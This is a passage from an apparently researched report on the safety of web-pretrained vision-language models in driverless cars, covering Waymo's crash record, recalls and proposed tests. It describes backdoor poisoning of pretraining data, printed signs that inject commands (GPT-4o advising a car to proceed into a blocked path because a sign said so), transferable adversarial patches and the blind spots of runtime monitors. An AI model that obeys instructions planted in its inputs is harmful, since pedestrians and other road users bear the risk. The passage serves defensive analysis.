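250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, yet the attack worked equally well on both.

The evidence on images is less clear. When Carlini and Terzis altered 15 pictures in a set of 15 million, their targeted attack succeeded 20% of the time, half as often as with three pictures in 3 million. The later experiment on LAION-400M used 1,000 pictures, but under different conditions. These results don't support a fixed number for images, so applying the figure of 250 to a vision encoder would be a guess.

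Filtering can still help even if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. If a filter removed 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to publish about 25,000 to get 250 through.

### Would a trigger survive training on driving data?

If someone plants a trigger in the web data used for pretraining, the model's response to it might survive fine-tuning on ordinary driving footage. That footage doesn't contain the trigger, so it can't correct the response, as with the yellow square that Salman and colleagues used as a trigger.

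Carlini and Terzis found that training a new classifier on a poisoned encoder's frozen features sometimes stopped a trigger from working, though they couldn't explain why. Training a new classifier didn't help against targeted poisoning, because the new classifier was vulnerable whenever the original model was. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a trigger would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant.

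A carmaker can't train the trigger away, as Salman and colleagues did with their square, unless it knows what the trigger looks like. Checking for false captions may not reveal it. One attack in *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences for CLIP-type models, adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention a banana. Every caption is still true, but the model can learn to associate the trigger with bananas. In their experiments, the researchers assumed that their copy of CC3M was clean to begin with.

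Attackers can also poison a model during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the attack's success, which depended much more on the number of poisoned examples. If the same is true of driving data, a carmaker that buys labelled footage from contractors should check it as carefully as the web data.

### Signs that give orders

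An attacker can also place text in view of the car's cameras, without tampering with the training data. Web-trained models can readily read printed words, so text in the scene can influence a VLM's answer much as the developer's typed question does.

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, used software to add misleading text to street scenes and asked four open vision-language models questions about them. On counting questions, only 17% to 35% of the answers still matched the reference answers. With text that addressed several questions at once, this fell to 1% to 4%. Background text was less effective at making the models misidentify a particular object, unless the object also had text on it. In all of these tests, the models only answered questions about edited images.

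In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs as well as digital ones. Their software searched for wording and colours that would make a VLM give a chosen command. They tried the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. First they added signs digitally to street photographs that the software had not used in its search. Then they printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. The table shows how often the model gave the command the attacker wanted.

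| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs, digital sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is very large. For InternVL2.5 it is smaller and, on the street photographs, uncertain, since the model often gave the wrong command without a sign and the rates with and without a sign both varied by about 15 points. In the robot test, the researchers removed the whole sign for the runs without an attack, so there was no blank sign for comparison. But GPT-4o's written explanation suggests that the words on the sign, rather than its presence, changed the model's answer. GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then advised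 it to proceed because of the instruction on the sign.

Burbano and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the cluttered roof had a sign, it landed there in 92% of runs.

Both VLMs were general-purpose models without extra training on driving, and both are now old, so the results don't establish how often the attack would work on Waymo's or NVIDIA's systems. But they show that testing only a few signs is a poor way to check safety. In one example, a sign reading "Proceed" did not work on GPT-4o, but a sign with the same word in different colours did.

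Defences against written signs are still mostly proposals. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out suspicious text or training models to resist it, but they didn't measure how well either works. A car that ignored all text would miss temporary signs at roadworks. Accepting instructions only from approved people might work for a household robot, but not on a public road. Asking the model to reason about whether an instruction is safe isn't reliable either, given GPT-4o's response to the blocked path. However, Chung and colleagues saw one model reconsider dangerous advice as it explained its answer.

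Neither paper tested a simple rule under which text could make the car more cautious but never less. The car would then ignore a sign telling it to proceed past a pedestrian. A false "road closed" sign could still stop traffic, as it can with human drivers.

### Does an attack on one model work on others?

An attacker usually won't know which model a car runs, but this offers limited protection because many products build on the same few encoders and can share their weaknesses. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes earlier work in which pictures altered to mislead CLIP also misled larger vision-language models at a high rate.

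In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested this on three driving models in the CARLA simulator. For each model, they designed a patch, a printable pattern without any words, by repeatedly querying the model. They placed the patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing in one scene and on a billboard beside a motorway in the other. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses a matching pair of scenes and explains that the first attack makes the model overlook the pedestrian, while the second targets its choice of action, so that it recommends turning towards a barrier.

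The table shows how often each patch produced the intended unsafe advice at the crossing.

| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the motorway, patches tested on a model they weren't designed for succeeded 62% to 74% of the time.

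Fernandez and colleagues' headline figure of 73% to 91% is a transfer rate, not a success rate:

transfer rate = success on the new model / success on the model the patch was designed for

The Dolphins patch has a transfer rate of 58.3 / 76.0, or 0.77, on OmniDrive. By the same formula, the LeapVAD patch should have a transfer rate of 72.1 / 71.7, or 1.01, on OmniDrive, but the paper gives 0.85. Correcting that figure raises the average transfer rate at the crossing from 0.82 to 0.84, so the attacks carried over slightly better than reported.

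It is less clear that shared encoders explain why attacks carry over between models. Fernandez and colleagues say that Dolphins and LeapVAD both use CLIP-based encoders and that attacks carry over better between them. But they list a different encoder for each of the three models, and the LeapVAD patch succeeded more often on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. With only five runs for each combination, differences of a few points mean little. A better test would change only the model's encoder.

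Combining several models' answers gave only limited protection. Fernandez and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, leaving it at 58% to 64%. A simple calculation shows why voting can disappoint. Suppose a patch fools each of three models 65% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least two of them is:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

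A majority vote would therefore do worse than a single model. If the car kept going only when all three models agreed it was safe, the patch would succeed about 27% of the time (0.65³). The real figure would probably be higher, since a patch that fools one model may be more likely to fool the others at the same time. The car would also brake whenever any of the three raised a false alarm.

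## Can the rest of the vehicle catch the model's mistakes?

The rest of the vehicle can catch many of the model's mistakes, as long as its other parts don't fail for the same reasons. Lidar can detect a pedestrian that the camera model has missed, but it can't tell whether a traffic light is red. Waymo's cars have several layers of protection and crash far less often than human drivers on city streets, but they have passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and driven into floodwater after slowing down for it. An extra sensor is little help when a car detects a hazard and then makes the wrong decision about it.

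### Sensors, path checks and safe stops

A camera records colour and fine detail but measures distance only indirectly. Lidar locates surfaces by timing laser pulses, and works day or night. Radar measures distance and speed, and works better in fog and rain. A car that combines them can brake for an object in its lane even if its image encoder was never trained on anything like it.

A rule-based check can reject a planned path that crosses an occupied space, leaves the road or needs more grip than the tyres have. How much this helps depends on where the check gets its information. If it uses the list of objects from the camera model, it will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list. A check that uses the lidar measurements directly can work without identifying the obstacle.

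Waymo has such a checking layer. Its VLM is also separate from the branch that handles fast reactions, so a slow answer from the VLM shouldn't delay emergency braking.

The vehicle's last resort is usually to stop, which is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis that shut down in San Francisco during a power cut.

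Developers disagree about how many extra sensors and checks a car needs. Waymo treats them as essential because even the best models still hallucinate. Tesla relies on cameras and a single network. Supporters of this approach argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap enough for every car, and that adding a second type of sensor creates a new problem whenever its readings conflict with the first's. Such conflicts are a real problem, since a car that brakes whenever either sensor signals an obstacle also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. But a camera-only car has no independent measurement to fall back on when its network misses something.

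### How often do two sensors fail together?

The chance that camera and lidar both miss an object is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. If the lidar also misses a tenth of the objects the camera misses, both miss the same object once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. That overlap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, so the sensors don't have to be very similar for this to happen.

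The difference matters at the scale of a fleet. Waymo says its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, which is about 3.9 million miles a week. If a car had to avoid an object every ten miles (an invented figure), the fleet would have 390,000 such encounters a week. The two sensors would both miss an object about once every two and a half weeks if their errors were independent, but 39 times a week with the overlap.

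Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail together. Heavy spray can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. A black strip of tyre on dark asphalt gives the camera little contrast and reflects little of the laser's light. The two sensors may also share a power supply, or feed the same trained network, which could learn to discount one of them. Improving the lidar in general does little to prevent both sensors from missing the same object if the shared causes remain, so engineers have to find out what those misses have in common.

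The car has only one type of sensor that can detect certain facts. Lidar doesn't record the colour of a lamp, so detecting Gal's red light depends on the cameras, perhaps with help from a map or the behaviour of other traffic. A second camera helps if a lorry blocks the first one's view, but much less if both cameras feed an encoder that discards the lamp's colour.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes

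A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when the system's output may be unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model itself (including its delays) and the model's outputs. A monitor should detect a single strange picture as well as a gradual change across many pictures. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), a survey, describes monitors that can also force the system to behave correctly or start a recovery.

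Some monitors check the whole perception system for faults. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) tested such monitors on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by simulating realistic failures. The monitors beat simpler methods, added almost no computing time and might have prevented accidents.

Others look inside one network. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which neurons switch on for the training pictures and raises an alarm when a new picture produces an unfamiliar pattern. One version raised an alarm on 4.58% of pictures of German traffic signs, and the network had misclassified the sign in 54.54% of those cases. The monitor therefore caught mistakes on about 2.5% of all pictures and raised false alarms on about 2.1%.

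Each false alarm may make the car slow down or stop, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges monitors by both the errors they miss and their needless interventions. Ideally, a monitor would intervene only when a perception error is hazardous.

Web-trained encoders can serve as monitors too. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used frozen encoders to compute embeddings for the street scenes in Cityscapes' training set. They then estimated how densely these embeddings fill each region of the embedding space. A new picture x gets the score:

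c(x) = log p(f(x))

Here f(x) is the picture's embedding and p is the estimated density. A low score means few training pictures had similar embeddings, so the scene is unfamiliar. The method doesn't need examples of the conditions it is supposed to detect or access to the inside of the driving model.

Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary Cityscapes pictures passed as familiar. The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures also passed, so lower is better. It includes a large version of each encoder, all with the same method of estimating density. Grounding DINO is a model that finds objects from text descriptions.

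| Unfamiliar pictures | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Objects added by software | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Real night scenes | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

Grounding DINO's results are good for a monitor that wasn't trained on these conditions. Of seven established methods, the best at detecting real hazards missed 43% of them. Web pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Keser and colleagues also tested encoders of the same design trained only on ImageNet. Grounding DINO's encoder missed 16% of hazards, compared with 44% for its ImageNet counterpart, but with a smaller encoder design the ImageNet version missed dense fog less often than the web-pretrained one (25% against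 53%).

The threshold would cause too many false alarms in a car. It flags 5% of familiar pictures, which at ten pictures a second means a false alarm about every two seconds. To cut this to one an hour, the monitor could flag only about 0.003% of familiar pictures, and it would then miss more unfamiliar ones. Requiring an alarm to persist over several pictures would help, but a car at motorway speed has little time to wait for them.

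Unfamiliar scenes are also not always the ones a model gets wrong. Keser and colleagues applied their monitor to networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel in a picture, and tested them on Indian roads. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each category. For one network, the average overlap was 43.6% on all the pictures and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor did find pictures with a higher risk of error, but discarding three-quarters of the pictures raised the average by less than six points, and the network still did badly on those that remained.

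### Can a monitor share the model's blind spots?

A monitor that uses the driving model's own encoder shares any blind spot in that encoder's output. If the encoder gives two pictures the same embedding, the monitor gives them the same score:

f(x₁) = f(x₂) implies c(x₁) = c(x₂)

A better density estimate can't change that. If an encoder discarded a traffic light's colour, the monitor couldn't use it either. The neuron-pattern monitor has a similar weakness, because a hazard that doesn't affect the recorded neurons produces a familiar pattern.

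Keser and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because the networks they monitored had their own encoders. A carmaker might well want to save computing power by using one web-trained encoder for both the monitor and the network it monitors, so that setup is worth testing.

A different encoder should reduce the overlap. DINOv2 separated pairs of pictures that CLIP had embedded almost identically, so it could in principle detect some changes that CLIP misses. But it was the worst of the three monitors in the table, possibly because it gives foggy and clear streets similar embeddings, which helps with recognising a car in fog but makes the fog itself harder to detect. Two encoders trained on different web datasets may also have trouble with the same rare objects, since largely the same things are rare in all web datasets.

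Input monitors have a further limit that a second encoder doesn't remove. They look for unfamiliar scenes, and a red light at a junction is about as familiar as a scene can be. Suppose half of a model's errors occur in unfamiliar scenes and half in familiar ones. A monitor that flags 84% of unfamiliar scenes, as Grounding DINO did for real hazards, and 5% of familiar ones would catch:

0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.45

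More than half of the errors would get through.

This kind of monitor is better suited to catching flaws that survive fine-tuning because the driving data never contradicted them. In the earlier example of the model trained in a sunny city, the flaw appeared only in fog, which a monitor trained on the same footage should flag.

### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record of any driverless fleet. It compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with an estimate of how many human drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

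For crashes with any injury, the rates were 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for the human benchmark. The difference over the whole distance is:

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841 crashes

The benchmark comes from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. Waymo adjusts it to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, removing the correction would lower the human rate to 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the correction.

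The figure for serious injuries is less precise. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes, which implies about three for its cars and 58 for human drivers. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths precisely.

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo also said in an earlier version of its page that the cities have no notable snow, and that the benchmark isn't matched for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

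The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently supports the general finding with older data, from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts only crashes in the federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

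The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, extends to 2026 and uses a benchmark weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. A new car with good automatic braking might do much better than that average without any advanced driving software. This is a reasonable objection to crediting the software, but people on the street still benefit if the cars hit fewer of them. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that a dashboard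 of totals can give too little weight to unusual failures and minor incidents.

Other companies' crash rates are unknown, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The crash record therefore can't settle the argument between developers who use several kinds of sensor and those who rely on cameras, or show how much any one protection contributes.

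### Which situations have caught the cars out?

Recalls reveal problems that crash totals can hide. In the United States, a company can recall a car for faulty software and fix it with an update, without taking it off the road. Waymo's recalls since 2025 include these:

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Had minor crashes with obstacles in the road | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Passed school buses with flashing red lights | about 3,000 |
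| April 2026 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones | nearly 3,900 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't show how often the fault occurred, because every car runs much the same software and a recall usually covers the whole fleet after a few incidents. A fault shared by every car is common-cause failure on a larger scale. One human driver may misread a set of cones that the next driver reads correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 in November. An update can also reach every car quickly, and Waymo finished the one for hand signals before it filed the recall.

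Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that in the flooding cases, a car could detect water on a faster road and slow down, but still fail to stop. The first known case involved an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) notes that a full remedy was still under development. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

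The school bus problem also continued after Waymo's first fix. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

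The freeway incidents have had the largest consequences. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing the danger to construction workers. The department noted that the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrections made after similar events in May. Waymo has since stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide while it works on a remedy.

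Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the incidents would not add to its crash figures even if those figures included freeways.

Waymo first responded to both the floods and the freeways by narrowing the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. This protects well when the company can predict where the hazard will be. It is harder to apply to school buses, which may turn up on almost any street on a weekday morning.

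The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car followed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car needed to store the instruction and keep following it while the view was blocked, and extra sensors on the same car might not have helped, because obstructions block lidar too.

### What would connect a failure to pretraining?

None of these accounts attributes an incident to web pretraining. A car that passes a school bus may have failed to detect the flashing lights, detected them and applied the wrong rule, or chosen the right action too late. Each fault could come from driving data, hand-written rules, maps or many other parts of the system.

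To narrow this down, investigators would need a record of the seconds before the incident, including the sensor data, the detected objects, the VLM's output, the planned paths and any path that the checking layer rejected. If the car had correctly detected the bus and its lights, the encoder would be an unlikely cause. The flooding reports provide a little evidence of this kind, since they place at least part of the failure after detection.

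If the record did point to the encoder, investigators would next need to find out which pretrained weights the developer started from, what is known about the data behind them, and what driving data the developer added later. They could then replay the recorded scene through two versions of the system that differ only in their pretraining. If only one version failed, that would be evidence that pretraining contributed. But two training runs on the same data can also give different results, so investigators would have to repeat the comparison with several training runs and many similar scenes.

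They would also need to know how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. Eleven incidents in closed lanes would be a rate of 11% if the fleet had met 100 closures, but about 0.01% if it had met 100,000. Waymo's crash page gives total miles, but not the number of closed lanes or stopped school buses its cars encountered.

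## What tests would be needed before relying on such a model?

A developer would need a series of tests, starting with the pretrained encoder and ending with the whole car on public roads. Tests on pictures can quickly show whether the encoder records the colour of a traffic light, but not whether the car will stop. Road driving shows how the whole car behaves, but proving safety this way is slow. At the 2025 US death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

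### Steps 1 and 2: What must the model see, and did its training data contain it?

The developer starts by writing down the operational design domain and everything the model has to perceive in it. For a taxi on city streets, the list would include every type of traffic light, children, wheelchair users, the flashing lights of school buses, police hand signals, cones and standing water. Each item also needs a distance. A car at speed v that takes time t to react and then brakes at rate a stops within:

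d = vt + v² / 2a

A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h. A model that recognises red lights only within 40 metres might therefore be adequate for a city street but not for a fast road.

Listing the requirements shows which ones have no test yet. But the list can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of, so it may omit a requirement as specific as remembering a police officer's hand signal after the officer is out of sight.

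Step 2 is to look for the listed items in the pretraining data. If the data are open, the developer can count them as Udandarao and colleagues did. For traffic lights, it should also check how often the caption gives the colour, which a sample can show. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, the sample needs:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / e²

If the share is around 2%, checking about 3,000 captions of traffic-light pictures would measure it to within half a percentage point. Such an audit finds gaps in the data, but the model may not have the same gaps, because an encoder can learn a colour from other objects.

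Often nobody outside the original developer can audit the training data, as with the closed WebLI data behind Alpamayo 1.5. The test record should then list the audit result as "unknown", and the evidence has to come from testing the model itself.

### Step 3: Does the embedding keep the colour of the light?

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six small vision-language models, two of them versions of the same model. They used the CARLA simulator to make sets of pictures that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present.

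The probes detected pedestrians and traffic barrels almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the image encoder onwards. They were much less accurate at identifying which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, even in a model fine-tuned for driving. Accuracy also fell quickly with distance. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test the colour of traffic lights (their nearest test was which of a truck's indicators was lit), but their method would provide a fair test of Gal's claim, which has not yet had one.

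Suppose a carmaker wants to use a frozen encoder on city streets. It renders thousands of junctions in a simulator, each once with a red light and once with a green one. Brake lights, pedestrians and waiting cars are the same in both versions, so the probe can't use them to predict the colour. Some of the signals should have their lamps side by side, because in an upright signal the position of the lit lamp reveals the colour.

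The carmaker should also edit real photographs, since an encoder may treat rendered lamps differently from real ones. Editing software can easily change more than intended. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark for edited traffic scenes, includes suitable checks: whether the edit is complete, whether the other road users are unchanged, and how much the picture differs outside the edited area.

The tests need separate results for different distances because the lamp appears much smaller from farther away. In images like those of Theodoridis and colleagues, which are 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a 30-centimetre lamp is about 58 pixels across at 5 metres and 6 pixels at 50 metres.

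The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

P(red) = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the embedding, with each number rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training pictures. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b. Theodoridis and colleagues trained most of their probes on eight simulated towns, used a ninth to choose the settings and tested on a tenth, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing streets.

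The researchers averaged the numbers from all the patches of a picture, except for questions about left and right, where they averaged two regions separately. A plain average is risky for a small lamp, because a lamp that affects only one patch out of 576 contributes just 1/576 of the average. The carmaker should therefore also probe the patches around the lamp, if the rest of its driving system receives the numbers from those patches.

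It should set the pass mark before seeing any results. A reasonable one is that the probe takes fewer than 1 in 1,000 red lights for green, with 95% confidence, at every distance up to the stopping distance. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting n red lights right in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The probe has to classify 2,995 red lights, each in a different scene, without a mistake. Theodoridis and colleagues tested 50 pictures of each kind at each distance, which is enough to compare the layers of a model. But even if a probe classified all 50 red lights correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. A higher error rate is acceptable for green lights mistaken for red, because those mistakes mostly cause needless stops.

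As a control, the carmaker should run a simple hue rule on the same lamps. The rule in *AnchorReasoning* confused red and green at least four times as often as the pass mark allows, so the mark is demanding. If a good hue rule also fails, the picture may not show the colour clearly enough for any model. The similarity of the two embeddings is a poor pass mark. *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses a threshold of 0.95, which is useful for finding suspicious pairs, but a lamp fills so little of the picture that many pairs could exceed it even though a probe can tell them apart.

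Now suppose the probe makes no errors at 10 metres, takes 3% of red lights for green at 30 metres, and classifies only 71% of all lights correctly at 50 metres. The last figure is worse than it looks, because guessing gives 50%. Theodoridis and colleagues correct for this:

a′ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42

The result at 30 metres matters most, since a car at 50 km/h may need that distance on a wet road. An error rate of 3% is 30 times the limit, so the encoder fails. To find out why, the carmaker compares four results at that distance:

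| Hue rule | Probe on encoder | Probe on last layer | Model's answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Wrong | The lamp is too small or unclear in the picture |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Wrong | The encoder loses the colour or stores it in a complicated form |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Wrong | Later layers lose the colour |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Wrong | The colour is available but the model doesn't use it correctly |

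Theodoridis and colleagues call it a perceptual failure when the information doesn't reach the last layer in usable form, and a cognitive failure when it does but the answer is still wrong. A perceptual failure in the encoder may call for close-up crops, further training of all the encoder's layers or a different encoder. Replacing the encoder would probably waste money if the failure is cognitive.

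The carmaker should try more training pictures and replace the probe with a small nonlinear network before concluding that the encoder is at fault. A linear probe can miss information that later layers could still learn to extract.

Passing wouldn't prove that the car stops at red lights. The planner might ignore the colour, or apply it to the wrong lane.

### Steps 4 and 5: Unfamiliar conditions, singly and together

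Step 4 tests the model on conditions that its training data did not contain, to find weaknesses that familiarity would hide. The difficulty is showing that they were absent. Besides finding the older ImageNet-C faults in LAION, Li and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence that their LAION-C distortions were less familiar. They found that the same models did worse on LAION-C, and they measured how far each test lay from LAION, using the Fréchet inception distance:

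FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of two sets of pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the embeddings spread around those averages. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

None of this is proof, because a test can be hard when the pictures contain little information, and Li and colleagues computed the distance with a CLIP encoder, so it misses any difference the encoder doesn't encode. A carmaker with a closed dataset can't do much better unless it invents distortions, and good results on those are weak evidence of how the model will handle spray or low sun. A carmaker that trains its own encoder can leave all night-time pictures out of the training data and then test at night.

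Step 5 varies the real conditions. Mallak and Maalouf describe a drive by its scene (two kinds), season (four), weather (three), time of day (two) and other road users (two), which makes 96 combinations. Testing each condition separately isn't enough, because the effects of two changes don't simply add up. Averaged over their policies, moving from country to city and from day to night lowered success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change did alone. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81%.

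Their results for the BLIP-2 policy trained in one setting cover only 16 of the 96 combinations, with 100 drives in each. A perfect score in 100 drives is still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in every combination takes:

96 × 2,995 = 287,520 drives

At 6.7 seconds each, the tests would take 22 days on one simulator running at normal speed, or less than a day on 30 simulators. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle, though building enough different scenes may be.

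Requiring zero failures is a bigger problem, because even a model ten times better than required would almost certainly be rejected. Such a model fails once in 10,000 drives, so it would fail about 29 times in 287,520 drives. A better rule allows up to two failures in about 6,300 drives per combination, which gives the same confidence. The same model would then pass any one combination 97% of the time.

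With 96 tests at 95% confidence, several unsafe combinations could also pass by luck. Each combination would need to complete 7,557 drives without a failure to keep the chance of any unsafe one passing to less than 5%.

A developer with less time can choose 12 combinations that together contain every pair of conditions. That takes 35,940 drives without a failure, but misses problems that occur only when three conditions are present at once. Some combinations, such as snow in summer, hardly need testing.

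All these numbers assume independent trials, and video frames aren't independent. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of one street. If each clip has m frames whose results have a correlation of ρ, the number of frames needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each clip has 30 frames and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.5, the developer would need 15.5 times as many frames as if they were independent, or about 46,400 frames from more than 1,500 clips.

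### Steps 6 and 7: Whom does the model miss, and does it use the picture?

An average can hide a group of people whom the model often misses, so step 6 reports miss rates separately for children, wheelchair users and people with different skin tones, and for each region where the cars will run. Small differences take many pictures to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

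n = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 7% would take about 2,200 people in each group. Few collections of street footage are likely to contain 2,200 different wheelchair users, so some of these tests will need staged or simulated scenes. A simulator can put an adult and then a child in the same place. The results show who is at greater risk, but not whether the web data or the street footage is the cause.

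Step 7 finds models that answer from habit. The tests that Gangisetty and colleagues ran with blank and altered pictures are a good template, except that their accuracy scores left out answers that were neither yes nor no. That is fair for comparing models, but with a blank picture a refusal is the right answer, so a carmaker should count it as a pass.

A carmaker also needs to test the model on pictures altered in ways that change the right action, such as switching a traffic light from red to green, and in ways that don't, such as replacing the advert on a bus shelter. Scoring the two kinds separately identifies both a model that never changes its answer and one that changes it for no reason. If the model outputs a path, the test compares its paths for the original and altered pictures. A path round a bend, for example, should change when the picture is replaced with a blank one.

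A model may pass this test by reacting to something other than the green light, such as a glow on the road that the editing software added with it.

### Step 8: From the simulator to the street

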